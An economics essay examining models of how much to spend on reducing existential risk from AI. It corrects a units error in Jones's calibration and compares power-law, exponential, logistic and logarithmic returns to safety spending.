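In the March 2025 text, the baseline program lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, or by 0.33 percentage points. If preventing a death ten years ahead is worth $7.5 million, that reduction is worth about $25,000 per person. The program costs 15.8% of income a year for ten years, which totals about $88,000 per person if income means consumption ($56,000 a year) or $134,000 if it means GDP ($85,000 a year). People would be better off with no program, so 15.8% cannot be the best budget for these inputs. Even removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only $75,000, less than either total.

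The problem seems to be in the first-order condition, $u'(c) = -\delta'(x)\,\beta V$. Raising the safety share by one percentage point costs 1% of income in every year of the period, but the left side appears to include that cost for only one year. The right side includes the whole benefit of $T$ years of spending. A year's GDP is $x = 1/T$, so one unit of $x$ is ten years' income, but Jones expresses the value of life as a multiple of one year's consumption. The value of life has to be divided by $T$ to put both in the same units.

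In Jones's equation, the first dollar of safety spending removes $4.23 of expected loss. After the division it removes 42 cents, so the best budget is zero. The running example, which expresses both costs and losses in units of ten years' spending, gives the same result for Jones's inputs, because an effectiveness of 0.069 times a removable expected loss of 6.1 is 0.42.

If 15.8% were a share of one year's income, spent once, a year's GDP would be $x = 1$ instead of $1/T$, $\alpha N$ would be 0.69 instead of 6.9, and the first dollar spent would again return 42 cents.

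In his introduction, Jones spreads the $100,000 that a person would pay to avoid a 1% risk of death over two decades, which comes to about 5% of GDP a year. That is what people would pay to remove the whole risk. Yet for a twenty-year period, his model recommends spending 10.2% of GDP a year to reduce the risk by 0.38 percentage points.

We solved Jones's equation with his inputs and reproduced all twelve budgets in his results table. When we divide the value of life by $T$, eleven of the twelve become zero. The best budget in the remaining case, which counts a future generation, falls from 29.5% of GDP to 4.9%. More than four in five of the random draws would give zero.

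The convention is older than the March text. Jones already had the same calibration and the same 15.8% in January 2025, and the slides from July and August repeat the equation and the results. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), still describes spending at least 1% of GDP a year as justified in most scenarios. The chapter's entry in IDEAS, an index of economics papers, lists no correction. *The economics of human extinction*, a government lecture published by the Australian Treasury in May 2026, repeats both the 1% and the 8%.

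A large safety budget may still be right, depending on the risk. Because the risk and the value of life are multiplied together in the equation, dividing the value by ten has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. With the other inputs at the baseline, Jones's 15.8% is the right answer for a 10% risk, and his 8.3% for a 5% risk. The survey of AI researchers that he cites found a median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Someone who accepts those figures, and that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk, still arrives at very large budgets, but someone who believes the risk is 1% does not.

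For the same reason, Jones's comparisons between different values of $\phi$ and $\xi$ are correct for a risk ten times as high, so they remain a useful guide to how budgets respond. His comparison of time periods is not a useful guide, because the missing division depends on $T$. At a 10% risk, the corrected budget is about 28% of GDP a year if the danger is five years away and 5.9% if it is twenty years away. Jones's figures for those periods, 16.9% and 10.2%, greatly understate how sensitive the budget is to the deadline.

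## Power-law returns to safety spending

If risk is a power of safety spending, the best budget is never zero, because the first dollar is infinitely valuable. The best budget can be zero under an exponential curve, with or without a floor. The term "power law" is loose, however, because economists also raise other quantities to a power, such as the share of output that people still consume, and some of the resulting curves behave much more like an exponential.

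### Risk as a power of spending

Suppose the local elasticity is the same at every level of spending. If the elasticity is $\eta$, and the risk is $p_r$ at the reference spending $x_r$, then

$$p(x) = p_r\left(\frac{x_r}{x}\right)^{\eta}.$$

With $\eta = 0.5$, quadrupling the budget halves the risk, whether the budget goes from 0.01 to 0.04 or from 1 to 4. Under an exponential, each additional unit of spending, rather than each doubling, removes a constant fraction of the risk.

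Aschenbrenner (2019) used this form in an early draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, the paper he later rewrote with Trammell. His hazard rate is

$$\delta = \bar\delta\,C^{\varepsilon}H^{-\beta},$$

where $C$ is total consumption and $H$ is the total output of safety goods, which range from pollution control to non-proliferation treaties and laboratory protection. One percent more consumption raises the hazard rate by $\varepsilon$ percent, and one percent more safety output lowers it by $\beta$ percent. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the discount factor in Jones's model.) The Global Priorities Institute, a research center at Oxford, issued an earlier version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper in 2020, and that version has the same hazard function.

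The function uses total consumption and total safety output, not amounts per person. Aschenbrenner argues that the danger of a nuclear winter depends on how many weapons exist, and the danger of climate change on total emissions, regardless of population. If consumption and safety output both double, the hazard rate is multiplied by $2^{\varepsilon-\beta}$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, it rises by 41%, even though society devotes the same share of its resources to safety. If the two exponents are equal, the hazard rate depends only on safety output per unit of consumption, as in the redundancy model, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Aschenbrenner calls equality a knife-edge assumption and finds it implicit in earlier work by the economists Martin and Pindyck, in which a constant tax on consumption permanently averts each catastrophe.

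### A budget that is never zero

In the running example, let $E_r$ be the expected loss at the reference spending. The planner minimizes $x + E_r(x_r/x)^{\eta}$. One more unit of spending lowers the remaining expected loss at the rate $\eta/x$ times its current size. Setting this equal to the unit's cost of 1 gives

$$x^* = \eta \times \text{remaining expected loss}.$$

This is the elasticity rule again, but now the elasticity is the same everywhere, so the planner can solve for the budget:

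$$x^* = \left(\eta\,E_r\,x_r^{\eta}\right)^{1/(1+\eta)}.$$

These are the results when the reference spending is 0.01 and the risk there is 2%:

| Elasticity $\eta$ | Best budget (% of GDP a year) | Probability of catastrophe that remains | Budget plus remaining expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 1.94% | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.24% | 13.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.74% | 8.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.20% | 3.0 |
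| 1 | 0.45 | 0.04% | 0.9 |

Under a power law, as under an exponential, the safety budget rises and then falls as spending becomes more effective. The exponential also has a range in which the planner spends nothing, but the power law does not. With a power law, none of Jones's simulations would produce a budget of zero, whatever the other inputs.

The best safety budget can be estimated by multiplying today's elasticity by today's expected loss. With an elasticity of 0.01, this gives 0.2, which is almost exactly right because spending hardly changes the risk. With an elasticity of 0.5, it gives 10, but the best budget is 1.0 because the expected loss at that budget has fallen from 20 to 2.

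A low constant elasticity $\eta$ is a pessimistic assumption because halving the risk requires multiplying spending by $2^{1/\eta}$, which is 4 when $\eta$ is 0.5 and about $10^{30}$ when it is 0.01. In practice, an elasticity that stayed at 0.01 forever would be hard to distinguish from a floor just below today's risk.

Under a power law, more risk also remains after optimal spending when the starting risk is higher. With an elasticity of 0.5, raising the starting risk from 2% to 20% raises the optimal budget from 1.0 to 4.6 and the remaining risk from 0.20% to 0.93%. If risk fell exponentially with spending, the planner would reduce it to the same level in both cases.

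Aschenbrenner's planner has one further reason to spend. In his model, consumption itself creates danger, so moving workers out of consumption lowers the hazard rate even before they produce any safety. Let $\ell$ be the share of workers who make consumption goods, and $\tilde v$ the value of survival relative to a year's consumption. Moving a small fraction $d$ of the workforce into safety costs a fraction $d/\ell$ of consumption. It lowers the hazard rate by the fraction $\varepsilon d/\ell$ because there is less consumption, and by $\beta d/(1-\ell)$ because there is more safety. At the best allocation the cost equals the benefit:

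$$\frac{1}{\ell} = \delta\tilde v\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\ell}+\frac{\beta}{1-\ell}\right), \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{1-\ell}{\ell} = \frac{\beta\,\delta\tilde v}{1-\varepsilon\,\delta\tilde v}.$$

The numerator is Jones's product of elasticity, risk and the value of life, but the denominator is new. Suppose the hazard rate at the best allocation is 0.2% a year, survival is worth 100 years of consumption, $\beta$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 1. Then there should be 12.5 safety workers for every 100 consumption workers, compared with 10 without the denominator. With the other values unchanged, the denominator turns negative at hazard rates above 1% a year, which means an extra unit of consumption does more harm through the added danger than it is worth to the people who enjoy it.

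### What the curve implies about spending nothing

The power law guarantees a positive budget because of its shape near zero spending, where it is hard to believe. The modeled risk grows without limit as spending approaches zero. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the reference values above, the probability of catastrophe exceeds 100% once spending falls below 0.000004% of GDP, or about $1.2 million a year for the United States.

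A hazard rate can exceed 1, so Aschenbrenner's version is mathematically consistent. But the rate becomes infinite when $H$ is zero, which means that the catastrophe happens at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Thomas Moynihan's argument that 300 years ago people essentially had no concept of a man-made existential catastrophe, and they infer that nobody was trying to prevent one. If $H$ includes only deliberate efforts, the function implies that humanity should not have survived the eighteenth century.

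A broader definition of safety goods avoids this problem, but then nobody knows the reference spending. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies these risks, put the world's spending specifically on existential risk at about $100 million a year in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this is probably a great underestimate of the quantity their model needs, because it omits the consumption that people give up to regulation, as well as work that guards against large and small disasters at once. The reference spending strongly affects the formula's result. If the 2% risk and the elasticity of 0.5 hold at a spending of 1 instead of 0.01, the best budget is 4.6 instead of 1.0.

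### A power law from not knowing the effectiveness

An exponential form leads to a more moderate power law when the planner is uncertain how fast the exponential falls. This uncertainty is realistic. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats how much safety knowledge a month of research produces as its central unknown, and notes that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard.

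Suppose that effectiveness in the running example is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8, so that its average is 1. A planner who knew that it was exactly 1 would expect a budget of 3 to leave 5% of the risk. The same budget leaves 55% if effectiveness is 0.2 and 0.5% if it is 1.8. On average, 28% of the risk remains, nearly all of it from the case in which safety work turns out to be weak. High effectiveness in the other case can't make up for this, because safety spending can't remove more than all of the risk.

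To allow for every positive value of the effectiveness, let it follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers, with mean $k$ and shape $a$. Its standard deviation is $k/\sqrt a$, so a small $a$ stands for great uncertainty. The expected share of the risk that remains is the average of $e^{-\kappa x}$ over all possible values $\kappa$:

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\kappa x}\,\frac{(a/k)^a}{\Gamma(a)}\,\kappa^{a-1}e^{-a\kappa/k}\,d\kappa = \left(\frac{a/k}{a/k+x}\right)^{a} = \left(1+\frac{kx}{a}\right)^{-a}.$$

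The first step works because multiplying the gamma density by $e^{-\kappa x}$ gives another gamma density, apart from a constant, with $a/k+x$ in the place of $a/k$. ($\Gamma(a)$ is a constant that makes the density add up to 1, and it cancels.) The expected risk is therefore a shifted power law,

$$p(x) = p_0\left(1+\frac{kx}{a}\right)^{-a}.$$

Because of the "1 +", the risk at zero spending is $p_0$ and the slope there is finite. The local elasticity is $kx/(1+kx/a)$, which is close to $kx$ at low spending, as under an exponential, and approaches $a$ at high spending, as under a power law. As $a$ grows, the uncertainty vanishes and the curve approaches the exponential $p_0e^{-kx}$.

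The curve bends because the makeup of the remaining risk changes as spending rises. At first, spending removes risk at the average rate $k$. Further spending removes risk fastest in the cases where safety work is effective, so the remaining risk comes increasingly from the cases where it isn't. With $k = 1$ and $a = 1$, a budget of 3.5 lowers the rate at which spending removes the remaining risk from 1 to 0.22.

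The best budget is

$$x^* = \frac{a}{k}\left[(kE)^{1/(a+1)}-1\right].$$

For an expected loss of 20 and a mean effectiveness of 1, it changes surprisingly little:

| Uncertainty about effectiveness | Best budget (% of GDP a year) | Share of the risk that remains | Budget plus remaining expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 5% | 4.0 |
| Standard deviation half the mean ($a = 4$) | 3.3 | 9% | 5.1 |
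| Standard deviation equal to the mean ($a = 1$) | 3.5 | 22% | 7.9 |
| Standard deviation twice the mean ($a = 0.25$) | 2.5 | 55% | 13.5 |

A planner with $a = 1$ should spend 3.5% of GDP a year, only slightly more than a planner who knows exactly how effective the spending is, but should expect more than four times as much remaining risk.

The change in the budget happens to be small partly because of the numbers chosen. Uncertainty raises the best budget when safety work is very effective on average and lowers it when the work is weak. At a mean effectiveness of 10, the best budget is 0.5 for a planner who is certain and 1.3 for one with $a = 1$, who keeps spending in case the work is less effective than hoped. At a mean of 0.1, uncertainty lowers the budget from 6.9 to 4.1. The two planners choose the same budget at a mean of about 0.6. They also agree on whether to start spending, because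 the slope at zero depends only on the mean.

The gamma distribution rules out an effectiveness of exactly zero, so this curve has a long, flattening tail rather than a floor. The earlier curve had a floor because it assumed an even chance that safety work was useless. Both curves assume that the planner commits the whole budget in advance.

Averaging over productivity is also wrong for a regulator who has promised a fixed limit on risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers a regulator who guarantees both a maximum monthly hazard and a maximum delay, and must meet both at every productivity that can't be ruled out. In its scenario, the final AI model would have about 57 times the permitted hazard without protection, so safety research must halve the hazard 5.8 times. At the paper's central value for productivity, that takes at least 17.2 months, even if all computing power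 goes to safety. The deadline leaves at most 30 months, so productivity must be at least 0.57 times the central value. At half the central value, 30 months of research would lower the hazard by a factor of only about 34, and the regulator would break the promise however good the average outcome.

### A power of the share still consumed

Trammell and Aschenbrenner moved the exponent to a different place in 2024. One objection to the older function came from the philosopher David Thorstad. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, an online digest of his work, he pointed out that the model makes consumption the source of danger, when the growth of technology is the more plausible source of the most worrying risks. Without that link, he argued, the model gives no strong reason to expect them to fall. In the 2024 function technology enters directly. With $A$ for potential output and $s$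 for the safety share, as before, the hazard rate is

$$\delta = \bar\delta A^{\alpha}(1-s)^{\beta}.$$

The paper writes $x$ for the share consumed, which is $1-s$ here. Society can give up consumption by spending on safety, for instance on pandemic detection, or by banning risky production methods. The authors believe the new model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. The model does address the part of the criticism about where danger comes from, since better technology now raises the hazard rate at any given $s$. But it still assumes that giving up consumption lowers the hazard from every technology, including any that is dangerous as soon as someone knows how to build it.

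In the model, $\alpha$ must be positive and $\beta$ must exceed both $\alpha$ and 1. A positive $\alpha$ means that, as pessimists argue, technology makes the world more dangerous unless policy responds.

The condition $\beta > \alpha$ ensures that a richer society can buy safety without becoming poorer than it was. Since $1-s$ is $C/A$, the hazard rate is also

$$\delta = \bar\delta A^{\alpha-\beta}C^{\beta}.$$

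Suppose output doubles while consumption stays the same, so the whole gain goes to safety. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, the hazard rate halves. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, it rises by 41%, and only a fall in consumption could prevent the increase. The authors argue that if $\beta$ is no larger than $\alpha$, avoiding catastrophe eventually requires consumption to fall to zero, which would itself destroy civilization.

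The condition $\beta > 1$ gives diminishing returns. With $\beta = 2$, the first percentage point of output given up removes 2.0% of the original hazard, and the fifty-first removes 1.0%. With $\beta = 1$, every percentage point would remove the same amount, and with $\beta < 1$, later points would remove more than earlier ones. The authors consider diminishing returns reasonable on first principles, and they support the assumption in an appendix with an outside cost estimate that implies a $\beta$ above 86.

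### Why this power law behaves like an exponential

The function has constant elasticity, as the paper says, with respect to technology and the share consumed, but not with respect to safety spending. One percent more safety spending lowers the hazard rate by $\beta s/(1-s)$ percent, which is close to zero for a small budget and grows without limit as $s$ approaches 1. For small budgets, this elasticity is about $\beta s$, the same as for an exponential.

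The resemblance follows from the series for the logarithm, $\ln(1-s) = -s - s^2/2 - \dots$, which gives

$$(1-s)^{\beta} = e^{-\beta s-\beta s^2/2-\dots} \approx e^{-\beta s}.$$

In the running example's units, the effectiveness is $k = \beta/100$. With $\beta = 100$ and a budget of 3% of GDP, 4.8% of the risk remains under the power law and 5.0% under the exponential. The best budget is 2.98% of GDP under the power law and 3.00% under the exponential. The two forms differ noticeably only when safety spending takes a large share of output. At $\beta = 2$, giving up half of output leaves 25% of the risk under the power law and 37% under the exponential.

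So with this function, unlike with a power of spending, the optimal budget is often zero. With $\beta = 2$ the effectiveness is 0.02, and an expected loss of 20 is too small to make the first unit worth buying. The paper's simulation also uses $\beta = 2$, chosen partly to make the graph easy to read. It starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and the planner spends nothing on safety for about a century. Once spending begins, the hazard rate immediately switches from rising to falling. Nancy Stokey's 1998 model of pollution, whose damage function has nearly the same form, produces the same abrupt reversal.

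### An unlimited first dollar with a finite risk

The authors call this turn potentially unappealing. Over the last century, they argue, both the danger and the effort to contain it have probably grown, the effort from almost nothing. Their function can't produce that combination, so an appendix changes the curve near zero spending. With a new exponent $\theta$ between one half and 1, and the terms rearranged, the variant is

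$$\delta = \bar\delta A^{\alpha}(1-s)^{\beta-1}\left(1-s^{\theta}\right).$$

At $s = 0$ the hazard rate is still $\bar\delta A^{\alpha}$, but its slope is now infinite because $s^{\theta}$ rises vertically from zero. Economists call this an Inada condition. With $\theta = 0.6$ and $\beta = 2$, giving up 0.01% of output lowers the hazard rate by 0.4%, about twenty times as much as with the original function. Giving up 1% lowers it by 7.2% instead of 2.0%.

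The planner now spends something as long as civilization is worth preserving. In the Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulation, safety spending grows smoothly from the beginning while the hazard rate climbs, levels off and declines. The long-run growth rates of spending and hazard don't change, because they depend on the part of the curve where people consume very little of what they could. An infinite slope at zero spending isn't enough to produce this pattern. If the first sacrifices reduce risk too much, society makes large ones from the start, and if this extra benefit fades too slowly, the hazard rate falls even in the early years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the range for $\theta$ to avoid both outcomes.

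In the running example, the variant raises the best budget from zero to 0.8% of GDP a year. The remaining risk falls from 2% to 1.87%, and spending plus expected loss falls from 20 to 19.5. Whether the best budget is zero or positive can therefore depend on a detail of the curve that barely affects how well off people are. In the variant, the first dollar also has an unlimited marginal effect on risk even though risk at zero spending is finite, unlike when risk is a power of spending.

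### Exponents that may not stay fixed

Aschenbrenner's 2019 model assumes constant exponents, which drastically simplifies how the state of the world affects existential risk. These exponents largely determine the model's results, including whether civilization can survive in the long run, but there is little evidence that they are constant. Safety technology might be crude today and powerful in fifty years. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5 now, but $\beta$ later rises to 1.2. Even with perfect measurements of both exponents today, we would predict that each doubling of the economy, at a constant safety share, raises the hazard rate by 41%. After the change, each doubling would lower it by 13%.

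People can also influence the exponents. Some ways of producing electricity or medicine are more dangerous than others, and a society that switches to the safer ones in effect lowers $\varepsilon$ without consuming less. The function omits this choice because it treats all consumption as equally dangerous.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner partly answer this in an appendix that drops the constant exponents. The hazard rate there can be any smooth function that meets some conditions, and new technology may even lower it at a given level of sacrifice. The main conditions are that returns to safety never increase and that the hazard rate is always at least as sensitive to the share consumed as to technology, both measured as elasticities. Their central lessons about growth and risk hold for all such functions, so they don't depend on the two exponents staying constant.

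The second condition, though, is a weaker form of the old inequality $\beta > \alpha$, and it must hold at every level of technology. If safety spending were ineffective for fifty years and highly effective afterwards, the condition would fail during those fifty years. The results also cover only speeding up or slowing down a given sequence of inventions, not choosing safer inventions or developing them in a safer order.

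## Logistic curves, thresholds and all-or-nothing budgets

With an exponential or a power law, the first dollar spent on safety buys more than any later one. A logistic curve reverses this at the start: the first dollars buy almost nothing, the dollars in the middle buy a lot, and the last ones buy little again. Economists call such returns non-convex. The curve is

$$p(x) = \frac{P}{1+e^{(x-m)/s}}.$$

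$P$ is very nearly the risk with no safety spending if $m$ is several times $s$. The threshold $m$ is the budget that removes half of the risk. The width $s$ determines how sudden the change is. As spending rises from $m-2s$ to $m+2s$, the remaining share of the risk falls from 88% to 12%.

Each unit of spending multiplies the ratio of removed risk to remaining risk by $e^{1/s}$, which is 7.4 at $s = 0.5$. An extra unit therefore removes little risk when the ratio is one to a thousand and much more when it is one to one. Well past the threshold, remaining risk falls almost exponentially, with effectiveness $1/s$. A logistic curve is therefore roughly an exponential that starts after the planner has spent about $m$.

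### Reasons to expect a threshold

The exponential form fits a stack of safeguards when any one of them can prevent the catastrophe. Some safety systems, however, work only if every part works, such as a ring of dikes, which can't keep water out if it has a gap.

Suppose a system needs all ten of its parts to work, and a budget of $x$, divided equally among them, leaves each with an independent chance $e^{-x}$ of failing. The system then works with probability $(1-e^{-x})^{10}$. The first unit of spending removes only 1% of the initial risk, the second another 22%, the third 37% and the fourth 23%. The system's reliability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, even though each part's chance of failing falls exponentially.

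*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes an argument of this kind about computer security. A security expert in the dialogue is told about a company that wants to build trading drones first and think about security later. She replies that nobody can add security afterwards, because every part that an attacker can reach, and every part that interacts with those, has to be robust. She puts the odds against the project at a million to one. Good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to one, but the chance of success would still round to zero. If a project starts with a 15% chance, she thinks it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise 15% to 47%.

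The odds are illustrative, and the company is fictional. The expert also thinks the wrong person is in charge, a problem that money may not fix. But her point about complete systems could apply to AI safety work that has to withstand an intelligent adversary.

A threshold could also exist because safety work needs a critical mass of participants. A new field may need enough researchers to check one another's work and train newcomers before it produces anything reliable. An international agreement may achieve little until nearly every country able to build dangerous systems has joined. None of these reasons implies a particular value for $m$ or $s$.

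### Two budgets that satisfy the first-order condition

Let $E$ be the expected loss at risk $P$, and let $u = p/P$ be the share of the risk that remains. The marginal value of spending is $(E/s)\,u(1-u)$. Setting it equal to 1 gives a quadratic equation, with the solutions

$$u = \frac{1}{2}\left(1\pm\sqrt{1-\frac{4s}{E}}\right).$$

If $E$ is less than $4s$, there is no solution: even at the steepest point of the curve, a dollar removes less than a dollar of expected loss, and the best budget is zero. Otherwise there are two. For a risk of 0.5% and a width of 0.5, $E$ is 5 and the solutions leave 89% and 11% of the risk. The corresponding budgets lie 1.03 below the threshold and 1.03 above it. With the threshold at 3.3, the running example looks like this:

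| Spending (% of GDP a year) | Risk that remains | Marginal value of spending | Spending plus remaining expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.499% | 0.01 | 4.99 |
| 1 | 0.495% | 0.10 | 5.95 |
| 2.27 | 0.444% | 1.00 | 6.70 |
| 3.3 | 0.250% | 2.50 | 5.80 |
| 4.33 | 0.056% | 1.00 | 4.90 |
| 5 | 0.016% | 0.31 | 5.16 |

The budget of 2.27 satisfies the first-order condition but is the worst choice between zero and 4.33. Marginal value is rising there, so the planner has already spent the dollars that achieve little and stops just as further dollars become worth more than they cost. At 4.33 marginal value is falling, so it makes sense to stop.

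A budget of 4.33 is only a local optimum. To reach it, the planner has to pay for the flat part of the curve, and the gains from the steep part may not cover that cost. The planner therefore has to compare the total at 4.33 with the total at zero. Here, spending 4.33 is slightly better because it gives a total of 4.90, compared with 4.99 at zero.

### From 4.3% of GDP to nothing

If the threshold rises from 3.3 to 3.5, the better of the two solutions also rises by 0.2, to 4.53, and its total cost rises to 5.10. Doing nothing still costs just under 5.00, so the best budget is zero.

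The switch comes at a threshold of about 3.4. Just below it, the planner should spend 4.4% of GDP a year for ten years, and just above it nothing. A budget of 2% would be right only if the threshold were far lower, at about 1. When the curve is steep, the large program is worth buying if approximately

$$m + s\ln\frac{E}{s} + s < E.$$

The terms on the left are the cost of reaching the threshold, the cost of going far enough past it, and the remaining expected loss. A budget just short of the switch equals almost all of the expected loss, a larger share than could be justified under any exponential curve.

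A planner close to the switch loses little by choosing the wrong side. Someone who spends 4.33 in the belief that the threshold is 3.3, when it is really 3.5, ends up with a total of 5.13 instead of 5.00. Splitting the difference is much more expensive. If two advisers recommend 4.3 and zero, and the government settles on 2.15, the total is 6.69 even if the threshold is 3.3. The program costs 2.15 and lowers the risk only from 0.50% to 0.45%. (A government that spreads its money over several dangers of this kind can likewise fall short of every threshold.)

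A marginal test at low spending gives the wrong answer even much further from the switch. With the threshold still at 3.3 and the risk raised to 2%, the best budget is 5.1, which reduces the sum of spending and expected loss from 20 to 5.6. Yet the first dollar of safety spending removes only five cents of expected loss, and under diminishing returns that would mean the best budget was zero.

An elasticity estimate is no more reliable. At a reference spending of 0.01, the local elasticity on this curve is about 0.00003, so someone who fitted an exponential to it would infer an effectiveness of 0.003 and recommend a budget of zero.

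### When nobody knows where the threshold is

In these examples the planner knows the threshold. Suppose instead that the problem has a sharp threshold at an unknown level $D$: spending removes the whole risk once it reaches $D$ and none of it before. The expected risk is then

$$p(x) = P\times\Pr(D > x).$$

This smooths the curve, and its shape now depends on the planner's beliefs about $D$. Every form considered so far can arise in this way:

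| Belief about the threshold $D$ | Expected risk at spending $x$ | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to be $m$ | $P$ below $m$, zero above it | Single step |
| Logistic distribution around $m$ | $P/(1+e^{(x-m)/s})$ | Logistic |
| Exponential distribution with mean $1/k$ | $Pe^{-kx}$ | Exponential |
| The same, with a chance $1-\phi$ that no budget is enough | $P[(1-\phi)+\phi e^{-kx}]$ | Exponential with a floor |
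| Pareto distribution from $x_r$ upward | $P(x_r/x)^{\eta}$ | Power law |
| Uniform on a logarithmic scale from $a$ to $b$ | $P\left[1-\ln(x/a)/\ln(b/a)\right]$ | Logarithmic |

An all-or-nothing problem can therefore still have diminishing returns. Expected risk falls with spending at a rate equal to $P$ times the probability density of $D$, so returns increase only where that density is rising, that is, where the threshold is more likely to lie slightly above the current level of spending than at it.

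A planner who uses the logistic curve with $m = 3.3$ and $s = 0.5$ to express uncertainty about the threshold is assuming a 90% chance that it lies in a narrow range, between 1.8% and 4.8% of GDP. With a wider spread, the curve's slow start nearly disappears. For example, if the threshold has a lognormal distribution with the same median and a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the probability density rises only up to a budget of about 0.016% of GDP and then falls.

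### Logarithmic returns to problems of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt's Global Priorities Project paper *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* also starts from a sharp threshold. It deals with one-off problems, such as answering a research question or changing a policy, where nobody can estimate even the order of magnitude of the effort needed. Proofreading a long book is different, because the time for a few pages gives a good estimate for the rest.

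Cotton-Barratt offers a test for this degree of ignorance. For no level of resources $X$ should we be more than 30% confident that the difficulty lies between $X$ and $10X$. He then argues that our beliefs should form a smooth curve on a logarithmic scale, probably with a single peak, and that this curve can't be very narrow. Such a curve is nowhere far from flat, so he treats it as flat between a lowest plausible difficulty $a$ and a highest plausible difficulty $b$. The chance of success before spending reaches $x$ is

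$$\frac{\ln(x/a)}{\ln(b/a)}.$$

Every doubling of resources within the range then adds the same chance of success. The next unit adds $1/(x\ln(b/a))$, which halves when spending doubles.

In the running example, let the threshold lie anywhere between 0.01 and 100, a range of four factors of ten with a 25% chance on each. Setting the marginal value equal to 1 gives

$$x^* = \frac{E}{\ln(b/a)}.$$

With a 0.5% risk, the best budget is 0.54, which gives a 43% chance of reaching the threshold and lowers the total from 5.0 to 3.4. Quadrupling the risk quadruples the best budget. The planner still has to compare this budget with spending nothing, because the first 0.01 has no effect, but the check is easy to pass: the program is worthwhile whenever $x^*$ is more than $e$ times $a$, here 0.027. The best budget still jumps from 0.027 to zero, but this jump is less than a hundredth the size of the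 one at the known threshold.

The marginal test at low spending also works again. When spending is just above 0.01, expected loss falls at a rate of 54 per unit of spending, because the threshold could be just above the current level.

These results assume a budget fixed in advance. If the planner can recognize success, spending $z$ without success shows that the difficulty exceeds $z$, and the chance of success per extra unit rises to $1/(z\ln(b/z))$. In the example, a planner who has spent 0.54 without success should continue until total spending reaches about 1.1. This reasoning suits a mathematical proof, where everyone can see whether it is finished, but a safety method that fails only under rare conditions might look finished long before it is.

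Cotton-Barratt simplifies by treating resources as interchangeable and ignoring luck, though he expects neither to matter much. If a problem might be impossible, the chance of success must also be multiplied by the probability that it is solvable. He also considers projects that combine a problem of unknown difficulty with a large, predictable chore, which sets a minimum on the total resources needed. If AI safety required both a monitoring system that costs 3% of GDP a year and a discovery of unknown difficulty, spending the first 3% would not reduce risk by itself, and the dead zone of the S-curve would return.

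For someone with no idea of the scale, Cotton-Barratt discusses a Pareto distribution as an alternative, which Fallenstein and Mennen had proposed for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. After $z$ units without success, the chance of success per extra unit is $\alpha/z$, where the constant $\alpha$ describes how quickly the probability of very hard problems falls. This chance also falls roughly in inverse proportion to spending. Cotton-Barratt finds the logarithmic version easier to use because people can guess an upper limit for the difficulty more readily than they can guess $\alpha$.

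### Evidence from research fields

AI safety includes many problems, so its returns might differ from those of a single problem. In a follow-up, Cotton-Barratt argues that fields with many disparate problems also have roughly logarithmic returns, because researchers solve the easiest ones first. Nicholas Rescher had reached the same conclusion in 1978 from the history of science, observing that first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially. Output proportional to the logarithm of resources would produce that steady rate, because the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line. New drug approvals in the United States follow a similar pattern.

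Cotton-Barratt expects his rule to break down at the very start of a field, where returns may be higher than logarithmic. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, and with the square root of that total in new ones. Under a square-root relationship, the first researchers achieve more per person than later ones. This is evidence against a slow start, though Cotton-Barratt doubts that counting contributors is a good measure of progress.

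Recent models of AI make a similar choice. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* and *Agreements Have a Clock* assume that half of baseline safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of the share devoted to safety. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quadrupling that share from its baseline doubles the second half, so safety learning speeds up by 50%. Safety learning has no dead zone in these models, but that is a result of how they were calibrated, not a finding.

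A steady flow of discoveries also doesn't guarantee a steady fall in risk. If discoveries grow with the logarithm of spending and each removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, risk falls as a power law of spending. But if a safety system needs ten components, nine discoveries may leave the risk almost unchanged. Rescher's data and Yudkowsky's argument could both be right, because the data measure the output of science and the argument concerns what happens when that output is incomplete.

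### An S-shaped curve in a model of AI safety funding

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, use a logistic function to ask when philanthropists should spend their money. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human-level abilities. In the model, a single funder starts with $4 billion and spends it on research and on influence over AI developers. The two combine into a quantity called preparedness, $S$. If AGI arrives, the probability that it goes well is

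$$Q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-l(S-S_0)}},$$

where $l$ is the steepness and $S_0$ is the level of preparedness that gives an even chance. In the medium case, the chance of success would be 10% if AGI arrived immediately, and $l$ is 0.10. In the hard case, it would be 4% with $l = 0.05$, and in the easy case 25% with $l = 0.20$. From these inputs, reaching an even chance takes almost twelve times as much extra preparedness in the hard case as in the easy one.

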